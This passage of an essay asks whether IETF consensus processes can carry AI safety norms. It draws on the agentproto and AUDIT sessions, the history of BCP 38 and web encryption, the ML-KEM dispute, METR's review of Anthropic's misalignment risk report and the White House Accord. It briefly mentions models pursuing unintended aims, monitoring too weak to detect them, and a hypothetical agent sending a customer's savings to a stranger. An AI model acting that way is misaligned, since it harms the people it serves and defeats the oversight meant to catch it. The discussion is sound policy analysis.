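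Anyone can propose a change to MCP or A2A. A small group of maintainers decides on changes to MCP, and the lead maintainers can overrule the rest. Google, Microsoft and other companies hold seats on A2A's steering committee. The IETF has no authority over either protocol, and the chairs of the Vienna session told participants that they could coordinate with this work but "cannot direct it".

The IETF held a BoF called agentproto on 23 July 2026 to consider whether to charter a working group, and counted 368 attendees. The proponents, from Huawei, Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile, wanted a new "session" protocol between MCP or A2A and the underlying transport protocols. In one of their examples, a user asks several agents to book a business trip, then says to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the right agent, possibly at another company, without disturbing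 the rest. The proponents argued that each existing system handles this in its own way. Their slides, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), also proposed a "framework" document describing how the pieces fit together.

The chairs ended with a non-binding show of hands on eight questions. The counts below come from draft minutes (IETF, 2026), which a co-chair compiled with an AI agent.

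| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
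| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People voted three to one for a group based on the draft charter, but rejected the charter's scope by a slightly larger margin. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete", and some of the no votes may have come from people who wanted to add something. But many speakers wanted a narrower scope. Brian Trammell asked for the minimum set of new features that agents need, since they are "just programs talking to each other". Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting for someone else to produce a proof of concept.

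The last two rows are the most awkward for a body that believes in running code, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement the result. The 42 offers to implement are a rough count, since the chairs added that question during the session and only 110 people answered it. Forty-two implementers could be enough if they included the teams behind the main agent products, but the main doubt in Vienna was whether they did. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, whose protocols already handled sessions at scale, would rebuild them on an IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of MCP was about to remove its protocol-level sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. MCP's developers were not hostile to the effort, since one of them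 had proposed a change to the draft charter.

### Running code without consensus

MCP and A2A support the "running code" half of the IETF's motto. Their makers released working protocols, other companies adopted them, and the designs changed with use. The proposed charter for the Vienna session already called both protocols "de facto" standards, meaning specifications that became common without a standards body adopting them. A committee that had started with use cases and a framework would probably still have been writing those documents when the session met.

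The rough consensus half of the IETF model is missing. MCP's maintainers may listen carefully to critics, but they have no duty to answer every objection, and a critic they ignore has no appeals process like the IETF's. Joining the Linux Foundation gave both MCP and A2A a neutral owner, which is useful to a competitor worried that Anthropic or Google might change the terms, but it did not give outsiders an equal part in the design.

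A company that ships a protocol first can still take it to the IETF, though. Google was already using its transport protocol QUIC in its own products when it brought the design to the IETF. An IETF working group then changed the design heavily, and the IETF controlled the final text, published as a standard in 2021. MCP and A2A have shipped but have not gone through the IETF's consensus process, and their developers have little reason to start it while adoption is going well. The two protocols show that companies can agree quickly when they all gain from compatibility, but they are poor evidence about disputes like AIPREF's, where working code cannot settle whether a publisher or an AI company should give way.

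### Who watches the agents?

The proposed agentproto charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. It gave the example of preventing a model from hallucinating, although a protocol could still limit the damage by asking the user to confirm an action. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion. Bisht did not expect the IETF to solve deepfakes, but thought a protocol should carry audit signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls and synthetic media. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that because sessions end and credentials expire, an audit trail is worth building only if someone can later identify who was responsible for the agent. The charter left identity and authorisation to other groups, including Web Bot Auth, and Ihsanullah asked whether any of them covered lasting ownership of an agent.

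Mirja Kühlewind had already proposed a separate session on such questions. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that agents acting for users across several services make it hard to establish accountability. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, less than three weeks before the agentproto session, but AUDIT did get a BoF on the agenda of IETF 127, the San Francisco meeting in November 2026. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour to debate its scope and charter, with use cases that included agents setting up cloud services for a company. (The atp group, which met the same week, works on a protocol called Authenticated Transfer and has nothing to do with agents.)

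The AUDIT agenda listed agentproto as related work, but it is unclear whether the IESG had chartered an agentproto group by then. AUDIT's participants were still deciding whether to begin work. Its proponents wanted to make an agent's actions traceable, a narrower goal than requiring the agent to behave safely. An audit record can show who authorised a harmful action, but usually only after the agent has taken it.

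## Whether engineering consensus can carry safety norms

The IETF has never set limits on what an AI system may do, so its record on Internet security is the closest test of whether voluntary standards can get people to follow a safety norm. For decades it has tried to persuade those who build and run networks to protect other people, with mixed results. Encryption now covers nearly all web browsing. But the IETF asked networks in 2000 to block packets with forged addresses, and in 2019 at least a quarter of the networks that researchers tested still let such packets out.

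### What the IETF asks of its own authors

Every RFC must have a section on security. Many early authors wrote only that they had not discussed the subject. In RFC 3552 (2003), Rescorla and Korver called such sections "relatively weak" and told authors to list the attacks a protocol resists, the ones it doesn't, and the ones they left out of scope, with reasons. They also defined a standard attacker, who can read, alter or delete any message in transit but has not taken over the computers at either end. A reviewer can check a draft against that description.

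The IETF has also refused to build some things. In 1999, a working group had to decide whether protocols should include features for wiretapping, which some national laws required. The IESG put the question to the whole IETF. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions* quotes WIRED's description of "four months, a grim debate, and thousands of mailing list messages". The IETF (2000) answered no in RFC 2804. One reason was that wiretapping laws differ between countries, so a body with authority in a single jurisdiction is better placed to design for them. The IETF also argued that users are best served when they know the security properties of their connections.

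The refusal kept wiretapping out of IETF standards, but the IETF could not stop companies such as Cisco from building it into their routers. Cisco described its design for lawful interception in RFC 3924, which the IETF published with an IESG note explaining that such designs are vendor-specific. Publishing it was consistent with RFC 2804, which had encouraged companies to describe these mechanisms openly so that others could find the flaws.

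After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which states that protocol designers should mitigate such monitoring "where possible". According to The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014), the RFC formalised a decision from the IETF's November 2013 meeting in Vancouver. It treats monitoring as an attack whatever the motive, so a working group cannot justify a weak design on the grounds that the police are doing the monitoring.

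These policies bind people who want something from the IETF. The IESG can hold up a draft that does not address security, but it has no such power over a company that runs a network or a website.

### Why encryption spread

Website owners adopted encryption anyway. Google's Chrome team reported in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, grew from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off.

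RFC 7258 probably helped encryption spread across the web, but site owners also had selfish reasons to adopt it. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search rankings in 2014. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, started giving away the certificates that encrypted sites need. From 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

The history of HTTP/2 makes it hard to credit consensus with most of the spread of web encryption. The IETF working group discussed making encryption compulsory but could not agree, so the 2015 standard permits unencrypted connections. The major browser makers then supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, which meant that any site that wanted the faster protocol had to encrypt.

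Post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, shows a similar pattern. It is useful long before those computers exist, because attackers can record traffic today and decrypt it later. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, says that 73% of human traffic to its network uses post-quantum encryption, according to Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026). But Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026) cites a Cloudflare figure of only about 15% for the servers behind its network. A few browser makers can update most of the world's browsers automatically, while the operators of those servers each have to make the change themselves.

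Browsers already offered the most common post-quantum method when the IETF published it as a standard in August 2026. Post-quantum authentication, which proves that a server is genuine, is much further behind. Even there, the IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication* describes specification work as "no longer the only constraint". Governments are now setting deadlines. Kernel-Error reports that NIST's standards will no longer allow the older, vulnerable methods after 2035.

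### The filter that protects somebody else

The computer that sends a packet can give it a false source address. An attacker can put a victim's address on small requests to thousands of servers, whose much larger replies then flood the victim. In BCP 38, a Best Current Practice from 2000, Ferguson and Senie said that the network where a packet starts should drop it if the source address does not belong there. That network is the best place to check, since routers further along usually cannot determine which addresses are plausible.

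A network that installs the filter protects other networks but still receives forged packets from networks that haven't installed it. It also has to maintain the filter and risks blocking legitimate traffic from customers who connect through more than one provider.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019) tested whether networks stop forged packets by having volunteers' computers try to send them. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks failed to stop them. The researchers got operators to fix 352 blocks of addresses, but found about ten times as many that remained unfixed. These figures are now seven years old, and volunteers are not a random sample. A test normally has to run from inside the network, so better figures are hard to get, and customers and neighbouring networks can't easily see who is failing to filter.

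Suppose a filter costs a network 10, saves it 2 and others 50. Installing it would leave everyone together 42 better off but the network 8 worse off, so the network doesn't install it. Suppose instead that encryption costs a website 10 and earns it 15 in extra visitors. The owner would gain 5, so they encrypt the site even if they don't care about surveillance.

Agreement does not do much to get the filter installed. Suppose eleven identical networks can each install a filter that costs its operator 10, saves that operator 2, and is worth 5 to each of the other ten. If all eleven install it, each gains 50 from the others' filters and 2 from its own, pays 10, and ends up 42 ahead. But any one of them could remove its filter while the others kept theirs, and be 50 ahead. All eleven operators could therefore sincerely hum in favour of BCP 38 and still not install the filter. A chair looking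 for rough consensus may never hear their reason, because a filter costing its operator more than it saves is not a technical objection.

AI has safety measures of both sorts. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, so a good standard for preventing such deletions could spread as encryption did. Delaying a model's release for months to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon looks much more like BCP 38.

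### ML-KEM and the security objection that would not go away

The IETF's long argument over ML-KEM shows how rough consensus works when participants dispute a security norm, which hardly anyone did with BCP 38.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, begins with two computers agreeing on a secret key. The usual method relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, relies on lattices instead. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) combines the two methods, so that an attacker has to break both. Almost nobody objected to the hybrid. The dispute was over another draft, which lets systems use ML-KEM alone.

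Opponents of using ML-KEM alone asked why anyone would drop the second key exchange alongside it. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, wrote that keeping the second exchange adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. If someone later finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM, an attacker could decrypt every recorded session that relied on it alone. The opponents did not claim that ML-KEM was already broken.

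Supporters had practical reasons for wanting the draft published. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, notes that some purchasing rules prescribe ML-KEM alone and that using it alone makes the opening exchange smaller. Products that do so already exist. The standards groups O-RAN and IEEE 802.11 asked the IETF to publish, and the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP wanted stable references for its own work. The draft would be only Informational. The registry would mark its methods "N" for recommended, which means that the IETF makes no statement about their suitability, while the main hybrid is marked "Y".

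The working group's chairs declared rough consensus to adopt the draft in April 2025, after two weeks and about 40 messages. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein appealed. The IESG asked an IETF participant to re-evaluate the decision, and the participant agreed with the chairs, but Bernstein (2026) was still contesting it in January in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*. By then the chairs had also asked whether the text was ready, and they reported in the IETF's *WG Last Call* thread that they did "not have consensus to publish the document as is". By Lee's count, a second last call went 22 to 21 against publication.

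The third last call ran from 24 June to 8 July 2026 and resembled Resnick's story of the recruited crowd. Lee called it a vote and urged readers of a cryptography mailing list to oppose the draft. A reply in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* objected that a last call is "not exactly a 'vote'" and that public campaigns had undermined it. On 19 July, co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. He wrote that raw counts do not establish consensus, but put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise.

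Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked within hours for the numbers and the method behind them. Salowey replied that no specific threshold defines rough consensus and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

The objections did change the document. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said the eighth version resolved his technical concerns, and the ninth added a warning about randomness after a comment from Jacob Appelbaum. But the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. One of them was that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of the registry entry.

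Ivezic seems right that the outcome was defensible but the counting was not. The IETF requires objections to be addressed but not necessarily accommodated, so a clear label and a warning may be an adequate answer to people who wanted no document at all. Outsiders cannot check this, though, because the chairs published a fraction instead of explaining why each main objection had failed. In Resnick's version, the chair asks the newcomers for new information. Sorting people by expertise is quicker, but it doesn't assess what they said.

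The IESG then issued a *Last Call* to the whole IETF on 30 July. Melnikov (2026) assessed the draft for the IETF's security reviewers in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* and rated it "Ready". Comments closed on 13 August, leaving the decision to the IESG.

That autumn, Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic had used unreleased models to slightly weaken the theory behind ML-KEM. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Latacora interpreted a US government statement as a sign that AI labs had also found a weakness in common elliptic curves. If so, adding elliptic curves to ML-KEM gives less protection than its defenders thought. But there is also less reason to trust any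 single method, so I would rather use both than bet on which one fails first.

### Two systems can work together and both be unsafe

The people arguing about ML-KEM could at least use formal analysis, which shows that the hybrid stays secure if either part does. The IETF usually tests whether independent implementations work together. That test would not have shown this, because insecure software can pass it. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, made it generate keys that attackers could guess, but the software still connected to other systems without trouble.

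AI agents can follow a protocol exactly and still cause harm. Suppose one company's agent asks another's to transfer a customer's savings to a stranger. Both agents follow the protocol, the message arrives intact, and the second agent sends the money. The running code shows that the specification is clear, but it doesn't show whether either agent should have acted.

For a safety norm, the closest counterpart to running code would be an evaluation that independent laboratories can reproduce. The laboratories would need to test the same version of the model and agree on the tasks, the scoring and how hard to try to provoke bad behaviour. If their results still differed widely, the test would need more work. Even matching results would not be enough to validate the test, because the laboratories could all be measuring the wrong thing.

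Current practice is far from this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR published a review of the part on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

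METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A second laboratory with only the public report could therefore have reached a more favourable view. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, also used non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

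METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to a common test because it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, but the exercise was a pilot and the companies chose to take part.

### What engineers could specify now

Supporters of the IETF's approach can reply that safety also depends on technical infrastructure, which engineers know how to test. The IETF has had a standard format for exchanging reports of computer security incidents since 2007. An equivalent for AI could specify how to record the model, the harm and the sequence of events, and two companies could check whether each can read the other's reports. A test of agent identity could confirm that a server accepts a genuine credential and rejects a forged one. Testers could check audit records by giving an independent program the logs of a business trip that several agents booked and seeing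 whether it can identify who authorised each payment.

Certificate Transparency is a good precedent. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a real website from an impostor, and in 2011 attackers obtained fraudulent ones through a Dutch company, DigiNotar. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, and the IETF published the specification in 2013 with only Experimental status. Two years later the logs helped Google discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. The logs let outsiders see the mistake, though they did not prevent it, and Chrome could punish companies that issued certificates badly. Since 2018 Chrome has required logging for new certificates.

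An AI incident format would need someone in Chrome's position, perhaps a large customer, an insurer or a government, to insist that developers use it. Otherwise it would have the same problem as BCP 38, because a developer that reported its own failures would be embarrassed while its competitors learned from them. Even a complete record would not make an agent behave well, and the proposed agentproto charter left agent behavior out.

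### The White House Accord

The US government has tried a more direct approach. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

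The Accord addresses some of the problems that undermined BCP 38. It names the companies, sets dates for them and has outsiders check their compliance. If all six accept the same costs at once, each has less reason to fear losing ground to the other five, although developers that did not sign can still gain by doing less. Unlike the EU's harmonised standards, the Accord has no legal duty behind it, and a company that hires its own auditor may be able to choose a lenient one.

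Auditing internal controls does not solve the measurement problem. An auditor can check controls such as who may approve a release and who must be told about an incident without knowing whether the model is safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar limit. The timetable is also odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.
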